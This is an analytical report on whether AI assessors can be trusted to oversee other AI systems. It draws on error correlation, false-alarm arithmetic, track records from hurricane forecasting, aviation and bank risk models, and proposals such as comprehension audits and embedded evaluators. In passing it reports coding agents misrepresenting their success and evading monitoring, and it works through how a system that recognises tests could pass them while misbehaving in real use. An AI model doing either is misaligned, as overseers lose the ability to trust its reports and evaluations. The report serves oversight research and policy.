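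AI assessors are quickly getting better at finding familiar kinds of fault. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how many errors models could find in economic policy research. The best models found about 30% in early 2025, and one found 99% in July 2026. If two assessors each miss only 1% of faults, at most 1% get past both, however correlated their misses are. Correlation therefore matters most for faults that assessors still often miss, which may include kinds that no benchmark covers yet.

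### When bad cases are rare

Even a 5% false-alarm rate can overwhelm reviewers if misbehaviour is rare. Suppose an assessor reads 100,000 transcripts, of which one in a thousand is bad. That proportion is an assumption, because nobody knows how common serious misbehaviour will be. If the assessor catches 80% of the bad transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, reviewers will receive 80 bad transcripts and about 5,000 false alarms.

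| | Transcripts | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 100 | 80 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 4,995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,075 |

Only 80 of the 5,075 alarms are real, so reviewers must read about 63 alarms, on average, to find each real one. After the first few hundred, they may start dismissing alarms without much thought. Another 20 bad transcripts raise no alarm.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on the assumed rate of bad transcripts. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them and severely evaded monitoring in about 2%. If 2% of transcripts were bad, then with 80% detection and a 5% false-alarm rate, about a quarter of the alarms would be real. OpenTools reports that the pilot produced 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.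 At the same detection and false-alarm rates, that ratio would correspond to about 4% of transcripts being bad.

A second assessor could filter out false alarms, but correlated errors limit this too. Suppose one case in a thousand is bad and people read only the transcripts that both assessors flag. If the assessors err independently, 250 false alarms and 64 real ones remain, so about 20% are real. If their errors correlate at 0.6, about 3,100 false alarms and 74 real ones remain, so only 2.3% are real.

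Hall and Thompson concluded that AI auditors are unsuitable where people must catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An analyst can make this estimate by subtracting the expected number of false alarms from the total number of transcripts flagged. This works well for common behaviour and badly for rare behaviour. In the one-in-a-thousand example, an analyst who thought the false-alarm rate was 4.9% when it was 5% would estimate that more than two transcripts in a thousand were bad.

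### Human experts fail together too

Human assessors also share weaknesses with the people they assess. FAA officials and the manufacturers' engineers defined a safe aircraft the same way, so both gave little thought to surviving a crash. Goel and colleagues cite research showing that recruiters prefer applicants with skills like their own.

Professional AI evaluators often have ties to the same companies and donors. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members carry out outside evaluations. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and the standard cannot remove an evaluator's fear of losing access to a company's next model. These are reasons to worry that evaluators will be lenient, although a conflict of interest does not prove an evaluation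 wrong.

Kohli estimated that a panel of ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, about twice as many as the AI panel. The comparison favours people because the answer most people gave was counted as correct, even if most of them had made the same mistake. They were also judging everyday sentences, so the estimate is weak evidence about experts who audit AI systems.

AI assessors' errors could overlap more than experts' errors do. Copies of one model have identical training, so a transcript that fools one copy will probably fool the others. Different companies' models learn from much of the same text, and regulators and firms already buy from the same few suppliers. In Kohli's study, asking the AI judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

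However, an agency can arrange AI assessors in ways that would be hard with people. It can keep an assessor from learning who built a system or what another assessor concluded. It can pair a strong model with a weaker one, or have one assessor read an agent's reasoning while another sees only the agent's changes to files. It can also test every candidate assessor on thousands of planted faults, which few human experts would agree to, and choose those whose misses overlap least.

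A person who is no better at judging than the AI can still add protection if they make different mistakes. In Kohli's study, all nine models disagreed with the human majority on 51 of the 1,000 items. Some of those items were probably ambiguous, but on others the models may have made errors that adding more similar models would not have caught. To keep their judgment independent, people need to judge at least some cases before they see the AI's verdict. Even then, evaluators who learned the job from an AI assistant may miss the same errors it does.

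## Whether a record of results can replace direct judgement

An agency can learn something about an AI assessor without following its reasoning, by waiting to see whether its findings turn out to be right. Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence about experts. If the records were good enough, it would matter less whether people could still check an assessor's work, because they could judge the assessor by its results. Hurricane forecasters already judge AI by its track record.

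### Scoring forecasts against the storm

Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts where each active storm will be, and how strong, at set times up to five days ahead. After the season, its staff reconstruct each storm's path and measure how far off each forecast was. They score computer models in the same way. They also compare each error with that of a simple baseline, which projects the path from the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms, and ignores the state of the atmosphere:

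Skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

If the baseline misses by 200 miles and a forecast misses by 50, the forecast has a skill of 75%. Without this comparison, a season of easily predicted storms would make every model look better than it was.

In 2025, the National Hurricane Center's official Atlantic forecasts missed by an average of 20 nautical miles at 12 hours and 162 at five days. Google DeepMind's AI model, in its first season, did slightly better than the official forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*, 2026). Its lead has since grown. Through September 6, 2026, its forecasts of storms' paths beat the official ones by as much as 30% at five days, and its forecasts of their strength were about as good as the official ones (Lowry, *The AI Model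 that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, 2026). A paper that DeepMind published in *Nature* in August found that the model's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day ones, according to *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (eNCA, 2026).

In October 2026, for example, conventional models at first forecast that Hurricane Isaias would hit south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model forecast landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start. The storm came ashore there, near Destin. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, whereas two leading physics-based systems forecast it a day or more too late, according to Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*.

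Forecasters rely on the model without knowing why it works. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, says this makes meteorologists a little uncomfortable (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). But they can see within days whether a forecast was right, and they can use the scores to judge when to distrust a model. In 2025, a European AI model predicted storms' paths well but predicted their strength less accurately than a simple baseline, because it badly underestimated how strong they would get. Its developers introduced a correction in August 2026 that cut the error to a third of its previous size in tests on the 2025 storms.

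Even here, scoring forecasts takes expertise. The centre measures them against a reconstructed storm path that specialists smooth by judgement. Forecasters also decide how to blend the models, some of which change their predictions sharply from one run to the next. But someone who could never build or explain DeepMind's model can still tell from its record how far to trust it, because the results arrive quickly and forecasts don't affect the storm's path.

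### Why nobody can test an airliner enough

The hurricane scores measure average error, which a few hundred forecasts can estimate reasonably well. Regulators often need to know that a disaster will almost never happen, which takes far more evidence to establish. In the United States, each safety-critical system on an airliner must average more than a billion flight-hours between failures. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) points out that a single system would have to run without failing for over 114,000 years to demonstrate this. Testing many copies at once shortens the wait, but not enough to make it practical.

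Engineers therefore combine tests with arithmetic. If two independent parts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, and the aircraft needs only one of them, the chance of losing both is 1 in 100 million. The calculation works only if failures are independent, as is also true for pairs of AI assessors. But birds fly in flocks, so an engine is more likely to hit one if the engine beside it has just done so. The tests must also resemble real flight in every way that matters, and nobody can be sure of knowing all those ways. Downer concluded that tests and calculations cannot support claims of one failure in a billion hours. Yet airliners in service have proved about as reliable as the regulators said they would be, which is the paradox in his title.

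He explained it by arguing that regulators do not really depend on the tests. A new airliner closely resembles older ones with long service records, so they can expect it to fail about as rarely. Three conditions make this possible:

- enough flying for rare faults to show themselves
- a stable design, so that the record of older aircraft applies to newer ones
- thorough investigation of failures, so that manufacturers can remove each fault that comes to light

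Airliner manufacturers forgo large gains to keep designs stable. Electronic flight controls and composite materials promised large fuel savings, but manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used both for decades. Accident investigation has been just as important. After two de Havilland Comets were lost in the 1950s, investigators found that cracks had started at the corners of the rectangular windows. Pressure tests had not revealed this weakness, and airliners have had rounded windows ever since.

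Nuclear reactors also have a dedicated regulator and the same kind of safety calculation, but they lack these conditions. The world had only about 400 commercial reactors in 2011. Even if all of them had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, their combined hours would have been about a tenth of the number needed to confirm the reliability that the US regulator requires. The designs also vary widely, and builders adapt each plant to its site. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed how much the failed reactors differed from others. Downer noted that if those differences make the accidents irrelevant to other plants, they make the accident-free years irrelevant too.

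### The same conditions for AI assessors

An AI assessor can read more transcripts in a day than a person could in years, but a transcript can count towards its record only if somebody later learns whether the assessor judged it correctly. Everyone can see the result of an airliner's flight, whereas usually nothing happens after an assessor clears a transcript to show whether it was right. People have to find most of the cases that count by checking.

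Frequent design changes are a greater problem. Anthropic published safety assessments of at least four Claude models between February and September 2026. An assessor built on one of these models might have only a few months of results when the next model arrived, and the systems it assesses change just as quickly. Downer's remark about reactors applies here too. If a developer dismisses an old model's failure because the new model is different, it cannot also cite the old model's successes as evidence that the new one is reliable.

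Investigators have begun to examine AI failures. METR's inquiry into the July attack on Hugging Face is a good example, but it was short and depended on OpenAI's cooperation, whereas aviation investigators sometimes spend years searching the ocean floor for one piece of evidence. Aviation findings also tend to lead to a specific repair, such as a different shape of window. Retraining a model to remove one fault may alter its behaviour in other ways, so a repair meant to improve the model's record may weaken it.

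### How many clean results are enough

Suppose an assessor fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is so high that this chance is below 5%, a clean record would be surprising, and statisticians would rule out that value of p with 95% confidence. The borderline case is:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

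The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean trials, an agency can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, and more if there are any failures:

| Failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | 30,000 |
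| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | 63,000 |

Concorde shows how easily people can misread a clean record. The supersonic airliner entered service in 1976 and had no serious accident until one crashed outside Paris in July 2000. Only 14 carried passengers, and together they made about 50,000 flights. Even if every flight had landed safely, the record would have shown only that the crash rate was below about 1 in 17,000. By comparison, a 1998 estimate that Downer cites is that someone who took a random airline flight every day would need 19,000 years to reach an even chance of dying in a crash.

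An assessor that judges whole AI systems would have a far shorter record than Concorde. If it cleared 50 new systems a year and none went wrong, it would have 500 clean results after ten years, enough to show that fewer than 1 in 167 of its clearances were mistaken. At that rate, it would need 600 years to reach 30,000 clean results.

Transcripts are more plentiful, but most are harmless, and harmless transcripts can't show how often the assessor misses a bad one. If one transcript in a thousand is bad, 30,000 transcripts contain about 30 bad ones. An assessor that caught all 30 would show only that it misses fewer than about one in ten. To know that there were no others, people would have to read all 30,000, which would take 15,000 hours at half an hour each. Planting faults takes much less work, but it doesn't test whether the assessor catches kinds of fault that nobody foresaw.

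The trials also have to be independent. The hurricane centre issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, but they covered only 13 tropical storms, and successive forecasts of the same storm tend to share errors. Similarly, 30,000 tests that a developer generated from 30 basic scenarios may provide little more evidence than 30 independent tests.

### New versions and behaviour under test

The 3 ÷ n rule assumes that the system being tested stays the same. When a developer replaces an assessor with a new version, the count restarts at zero unless there is good reason to think that the new version fails in the same way and as rarely. Even a small change can make a long record unreliable. The Boeing 737 had been flying for decades when Boeing added MCAS, flight-control software that contributed to two fatal crashes.

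AI weather models also change often, sometimes within weeks, but forecasters can immediately score a new version on old storms, then check it against the next storm. Testing on past cases is less informative for an AI assessor. Developers can run a new version on old transcripts with known faults, but it will have to assess newer AI systems, which may misbehave in ways that no old transcript shows. The new version may also have seen the old transcripts in training.

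The rule is also reliable only if trials resemble real use, and they don't if a system recognises tests and behaves better in them. Suppose a system misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 real tasks, ten times the limit of 1 in 10,000, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 95% of tests, only 1,500 of 30,000 trials can expose it, and it has a 22% chance of passing them all. If it behaved the same way in tests as in real use, that chance would be less than one in ten trillion. A system that recognised every test could pass any number of them. The same problem arises if an assessor works more carefully on transcripts that look planted.

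Results from real use avoid this problem, as long as someone can find out what the system did. But collecting them exposes the public to the risk while the record builds up.

### Banks that estimated their own risk

Evaluators can score a hurricane model without its maker's help, and Google gains nothing from a wrong forecast. Banking supervisors have worked under less favourable conditions, relying on models that belong to the banks they supervise.

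A bank has to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. Until 2007, international rules set a flat capital requirement for ordinary business loans. The Basel II agreement then let banks use their own models to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, and a lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital. Supervisors had to approve every model. Banks also had to check their models each year against actual defaults and correct them if the two did not match, so the regime included a track record from the beginning.

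*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) examined how this worked in Germany from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 large ones adopted the new approach, moving their loans to it one portfolio at a time as supervisors approved the models. Meanwhile, they reported default estimates for the portfolios still awaiting approval, but these had no effect on capital. Two banks lending to the same company might therefore both estimate its chance of defaulting within a year, while only one of the estimates set a capital requirement.

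For the same company in the same year, estimates were 22 to 29% lower when they set the capital requirement. The averages show the same pattern:

| | Estimate set the capital | Estimate did not set the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated default rate | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Where default estimates determined how much capital banks had to hold, they were too low in all five years, which included a downturn and a recovery. Had the banks used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion in capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%. The error was proportionally largest for the loans that banks rated safest, where a lower estimate also saved the most capital. Among the quarter of loans rated safest, the average estimated default rate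 was 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted.

Banks charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, which suggests they knew the risk was higher than they reported, although interest rates were available for only a small share of the loans. Behn and colleagues do not describe this as outright fraud. They found no significant drop in a bank's risk estimate for an existing borrower when the loan moved to the new rules. The underestimation was worse for loans made in the year after the reform than for those made in the year before. This may be because lenders became less inclined to record unflattering impressions of a borrower once doing so would raise the bank's capital requirement. The result resembles Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable when people have a reason to influence it.

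The approved models were better than the others at telling risky borrowers from safe ones. A supervisor who tested only how well they ranked borrowers by risk would have thought well of them. An AI assessor could similarly be good at identifying the more dangerous of two systems while understating the danger of both.

### Why the defaults did not correct the models

Loan defaults are far easier to observe than hidden faults in AI systems, and they appear within a year or so. Yet the underestimates lasted throughout the study. Behn and colleagues partly blame complexity, since many banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters in total, and supervisors could hardly examine them all closely.

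Small samples may also have made the problem harder to see. Confirming a default rate of 0.06% takes about 5,000 loans that all go a year without a default. At the true rate of 0.53%, a bank with 200 such loans would still see no defaults in about one year in three. Nobody looking at that bank alone could have been sure that its model was wrong. The researchers could see the bias because they pooled about 238,000 loan records across banks and had a comparison group.

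Supervisors later sent specialists into the banks to inspect the models and grade each fault by severity. In 2016, the European Central Bank began a multi-year review of internal models. Beyer and Kund, in *Severity over quantity*, count 267 inspections between 2014 and 2020 that ended with an order to hold extra capital until the bank had fixed its model. The extra capital totalled tens of billions of euros, while the central bank's fines and other sanctions over the same period came to €44.3 million. A small number of severe faults, mostly in how banks handled their data, accounted for most of the extra capital. Many other models showed no sign of understating risk.

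Regulators also set a minimum for the models' estimates of default risk, and a more recent "output floor" limits how much a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models. These limits protect the public even when nobody has noticed that a model is wrong, but they also make banks treat some safe loans as riskier than they are.

So the outcome data were valuable but not sufficient. People outside the banks had to collect the data and find a fair comparison, and inspectors had to understand the models well enough to say what was wrong with them. An AI regulator that left developers to keep their own assessors' records would probably do no better than the banking supervisors did at first. A regulator might also learn from decisions in which a developer has its own money at stake, such as a refusal to let a model it has declared safe run unattended on its own servers. In banking,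 interest rates were a better guide to default than the estimates banks gave their supervisors.

### Which harms leave a record in time

A record of results can build up for harms that are common, limited in size, quick to appear and easy to trace. If an AI assessor approves software that then crashes, the mistake is obvious. Within a year, an agency could rank assessors much as forecasters rank hurricane models, as long as it also checked a random sample of the cases they had approved.

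Harms that are spread thinly over many people take longer to show up in the results. Suppose an AI adviser steers customers towards slightly worse loans. Each customer's loss looks like bad luck, and the pattern appears only when somebody compares the customers with similar people who did not use the adviser. The German study had a comparison group because banks changed over gradually. If everyone adopts an AI system at once, there is no such group, so an agency would have to plan the comparison before the system came into general use.

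For rare and irreversible harms, such as an AI system helping someone release a dangerous virus, the first clear failure may be the disaster itself. A clean record before then would be reassuring only if it were far longer than any current model is likely to have. Near misses provide earlier evidence, as they do in aviation, and the July attack on Hugging Face was arguably one. But to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from the number of near misses, people need a theory of how one leads to the other, and they cannot use the record to check whether that theory is right.

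Downer faced the same problem with reactors, and argued that if nobody can know the probability of a major accident, governments should go back to studying the consequences. An American study did this in 1957, but another in 1975 put an end to such work by concluding that major accidents were too improbable to consider. For the same reason, he argued that governments should reconsider practices such as building several reactors on one site, where an accident at one can damage the others. An AI regulator could likewise ask how much harm a system could do if its assessor were wrong, and how many essential services would fail together because they all ran on copies of the same model.

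## What keeps human competence in place

Planting faults, investigating failures and scoring an AI assessor against later results all require people who can still judge an AI system for themselves. Whether enough such people remain depends partly on what institutions do to keep them. Airlines and nuclear weapons laboratories have spent decades trying to preserve skills their staff rarely use at work.

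### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots stalled the aircraft and did not recover, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators recommended more training in flying by hand at high altitude. Pilots have little chance to practise this on ordinary flights, because the rules for closely spaced traffic at those heights require an automatic system to hold the aircraft's altitude.

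In January 2013, the FAA urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed. Later that year it issued a training rule, and since March 2019 American airline pilots have had to use simulators to practise handling stalls and unreliable speed readings and flying arrivals and departures by hand. The agency estimated that the whole rule, which also covers other training, would cost the industry $274 million to $354 million.

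There is good evidence that practice helps maintain competence. In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), 126 airline pilots flew a precision approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did.

Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft, even if they seldom practised. They had much more trouble tracking their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Those who usually kept thinking about the flight while the automation flew had retained these mental skills better. If the same is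 true of people who evaluate AI, they could still read transcripts fluently while losing their sense of what to look for.

It is harder to show that the official remedies worked. The US transportation department's inspector general reported in 2016 that the FAA could not readily tell how often airline pilots flew by hand and had no adequate way to assess their manual skills or their monitoring of the automation. Fatal accidents are too rare to show whether the simulator training has prevented any.

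### Weapons designers without explosions

The United States carried out its last explosive nuclear test in September 1992. Until then, designers could check their predictions against test results. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed some of these designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argued that drawings and computer programs hold only part of what a designer knows. The programs simplify the physics, so someone has to judge how far a real weapon will depart from the calculation. British scientists had worked on the wartime American bomb, yet Britain still had to solve many of the problems again when it built its own. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if a whole generation stopped designing weapons, the skill could lapse and later builders would have to reinvent it.

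The American nuclear weapons laboratories replaced test explosions with other kinds of practice. The government paid for supercomputers, a giant laser and experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction, under a programme initially planned at about $4.5 billion a year. Designers also check their computer programs against records of more than 1,000 past explosions. Congress later added a programme to give staff practice at every stage from first concept to production.

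Most of the evidence that this has worked comes from the laboratories. Their directors report on the weapons every year and have not called for a return to explosive testing. They may well be right, but the laboratories gave up those tests, which are the decisive check on a designer's judgement.

Production skill did lapse in at least one case. Fogbank is a secret material used in a warhead that the US government began refurbishing in the 2000s. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and that almost all the staff who knew how had retired or left. The agency spent $69 million on the problem, and the refurbishment fell at least a year behind schedule.

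*Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, a 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal, describes how engineers recreated the old process but still got a faulty product. They found that an impurity in one of the original ingredients had been essential and modern cleaning removed it. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even perfect notes from them would have left it out. The engineers recovered the skill because they could test each new batch and see that it was faulty. An agency that wanted to rebuild its ability to judge AI would need a similar way to test its judgments, such as an archive of old cases whose correct verdicts people had established independently.

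### Examining the people who build AI

Some staff at AI developers already report losing touch with their own work. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its research and development work by August 2026. This means that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result, which they can do without understanding the work.

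*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, published in October 2026 by Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield, proposes testing whether people understand the AI research they are responsible for. An auditor picks a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and questions the team responsible, as in the oral defence of a thesis. The team gets short notice and can use AI to find and display its work, but not to analyse it or answer questions.

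Somebody in the room must be able to answer the auditors' questions about each important aspect, but no single person has to know everything. The team needs a deep understanding of the design, the software and the reasons for its decisions, and good familiarity with the findings. It does not have to explain why the model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can fully do that. The auditors look for evidence that people understood the work when they approved it, rather than learning it just before the meeting.

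The auditors would ideally come from outside the company, know the field as well as the company's experts, and stay long enough to learn its systems. If a team fails an audit, the company must pause any release that depends on the team's work until the team has corrected the problem. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its authority to release anything. If the only person who understood an important system leaves, colleagues who want to keep building on it have perhaps two months to show that they understand it.

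Auditors can examine only a sample of the work. If they choose pieces at random and a quarter of all pieces would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Random audits can therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding, but they are likely to miss a single badly understood component unless auditors have a clue about where to look.

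Bodkin and colleagues also examined code review in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by 183%. Human reviewers' comments per line fell to 36% of the early-2024 rate on code that showed signs of AI use and to 46% on other code. Reviewers therefore seem to have been commenting about as much as before on nearly three times as much code. That looks more like a failure to keep up than carelessness, although the number of comments is weak evidence of how well anyone understood the code.

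Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a leading AI company. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that:

- auditors may go easy on a company that pays them or controls their access
- an auditor with too little expertise or time may accept a superficial answer
- staff may cram, or secretly use AI during the meeting
- companies may blame individuals for failures of the whole organisation
- competition may push companies to weaken the audits
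- secret projects may escape them

They would keep the results out of performance reviews and ban retaliation, so that staff have less reason to cheat. Even so, a team whose release could be paused has a strong reason to hide what it doesn't know. A trial in which everyone passed would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the audit was too easy.

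Of the measures proposed for AI, these audits come closest to testing what people can do unaided. But they test whether people can explain work they have already accepted, which is easier than finding a fault that nobody has mentioned. A team could explain every design decision in the Makena index of newborn health and still not notice that the index left out stillbirths.

### Evaluators inside the companies

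Outside evaluators have long complained that they have too little access to AI models. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, states that METR, Apollo Research and the US government's testing centre lack the time and model access they need for rigorous tests. In a May post, Apollo Research (2026), which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, called for deeper access, including to models' internal workings, because models can recognise when they are being tested.

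Two companies have since given independent evaluators internal access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR employees have much the same access as its own staff, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

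OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

This resembles the FAA's use of manufacturers' engineers, except that the evaluators do not work for the company whose product they evaluate. Apollo Research accepts that outsiders cannot feasibly learn as much about a company's training runs as the company knows. But it argues that detecting a model with hidden aims also takes other skills, which an outside group can build by working with several developers. This requires more than one developer to take part.

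A redacted report can still be useful if readers know what they are missing. In its assessment of four companies in early 2026, METR stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark each conclusion that relied on non-public evidence. Readers can therefore tell where they have to trust METR because they cannot check the evidence themselves.

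Access should help most against misled evaluation, because an evaluator who can see a model at work inside the company does not have to rely on tests that the model may recognise. It helps much less with the volume of material. Three people with access to 1,300 transcripts still needed an AI model to read them, and six people inside Anthropic have far more to read. According to Bodkin and colleagues, neither company's commitment includes testing whether its staff understand their work.

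### Putting experts' criteria into an AI judge

Another approach is to extract what experts know and give it to an AI judge. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe how their company, Forum AI, does this. In interviews, senior practitioners, such as former intelligence directors and hospital leaders, look at actual AI answers and explain what they notice and what would change their minds. A small team turns the interviews into written standards, which other experts use to label a set of examples. Engineers then adjust the AI judge until it agrees with the experts about as closely as they agree with one another, or until it stops improving. The standards stay fixed during this last step so that nobody can redefine a good answer to suit the judge.

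The first test was on AI answers about the news. Two experts rated neutrality with an agreement of 0.72, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The judge's F1 score against the experts' consensus was 0.86. F1 also runs from 0 to 1 and balances false alarms against missed cases. On source quality, the judge did much better than leading models that had not been through the process. These results come from the company that sells the method and concern a task that experienced journalists already do well.

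Goldfarb and colleagues rely on a 2009 finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein that expert intuition is reliable only where a field has regular patterns and people have had long practice with feedback. These conditions may hold for judging a news source, but they probably don't hold for judging whether a new AI system has a hidden aim, since few people have ever received clear feedback on such a judgement.

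Like the Fogbank records, written criteria leave out whatever experts don't know they are doing. The interviews ask about particular cases, which may bring out habits that nobody would think to mention in the abstract. But the standards and examples need revision as AI changes. The company keeps about 65% of its test questions fixed and replaces the rest over time. If the AI judge takes over the routine cases, fewer people will get the practice they need to label new ones.

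### What the law requires

Article 4 of the EU AI Act, on AI literacy, began to apply on February 2, 2025. Its original wording requires organisations that supply or use AI to do what they can to give their staff a sufficient understanding of it, but doesn't include an exam. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that governments merely encourage such training instead, also without an exam.

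Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not specify how much understanding is enough or how to measure it.

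An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices (*The National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). An AI system that only grades other AI models would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 14 may never apply to the assessors that developers rely on most.

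An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large developers of the most advanced AI to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. It is the first American state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An outside auditor may find evidence that a company overlooked or withheld, but an audit does not show that anyone at the company could evaluate a model without AI. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for advanced AI that requires staff to show they understand the AI before developing it further.

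Other industries do test people. American law requires nuclear reactor operators to pass a practical test every year and a written one every two years to keep their licences. But a reactor changes little between tests, so the next test is much easier to write.

### Responsibility for the whole process

Some financial regulators doubt that having a person check each AI output is the right goal. Companies told the Bank of England in early 2026 that the practice was breaking down as they used more AI (Jakubowski (2026), in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*). In June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said that relying on a person to approve everything AI agents do was "unlikely to be realistic" (Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*). She suggested that regulators may need better ways of holding firms accountable.

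Officials at the Bank and at the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, go further and regard checking individual outputs as inadequate, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, an article on the trade website Risk.net. They want firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the entire process, as firms would if it involved no AI.

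There are good reasons to hold executives accountable for AI systems. A clerk who approves 500 AI decisions a day can't do much about a badly designed system, whereas an executive can narrow what the system may do, pay for better tests or withdraw it. Research from the 1990s by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found that people who feel accountable for their decisions check automated advice more carefully. Accountability gives people a reason to find out whether a system is safe, but they still need the ability to do so. Many of the executives responsible for German banks' risk models probably could not have found the errors in them.

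In its draft guidance of June 2026, the FSB wrote that overseers need the ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and that firms should assess whether their overseers are effective. It recommended investigating reviewers who approve everything. It also allowed AI to do the monitoring in some cases, as long as people remained accountable.

But a firm can't tell from a high approval rate alone whether a reviewer is checking carefully. If an AI system is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer approves 990 decisions out of 1,000, and one who barely reads them might approve nearly as many. The firm can find out by planting errors and seeing whether the reviewer catches them.

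In its final guidance, published on October 15, the board called for more human involvement than it had in the draft, including closer oversight of riskier uses and clear rules for when an agent must seek a person's approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The board also dropped the draft's suggestion that firms treat AI agents as "synthetic employees", and warned that agents do not reason like people. The two positions are compatible if people keep making the important approvals and stop pretending to review the rest.

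### Money, people and time

The measures guard against different failures, and none makes people regularly evaluate an AI system without AI.

| Measure | Skill loss | Outpacing | Misled evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension audits | Can reveal it among developers' staff | Can halt work that staff no longer follow | Little effect |
| Evaluators inside companies | Little effect | Little effect, since they are few | Gives evidence beyond formal tests |
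| Expert-built criteria | May make it worse | Extends experts' judgement to many more cases | Little effect, since a system could learn to satisfy the criteria |
| EU Articles 4 and 14 | Training, but no test of skill | Power to override or stop a system | Little effect |
| Illinois audits | No direct effect | No direct effect | May uncover evidence that a company missed or withheld |
| Responsibility for the whole process | A reason to prevent it | A reason to limit what agents may do | A reason to demand better evidence |

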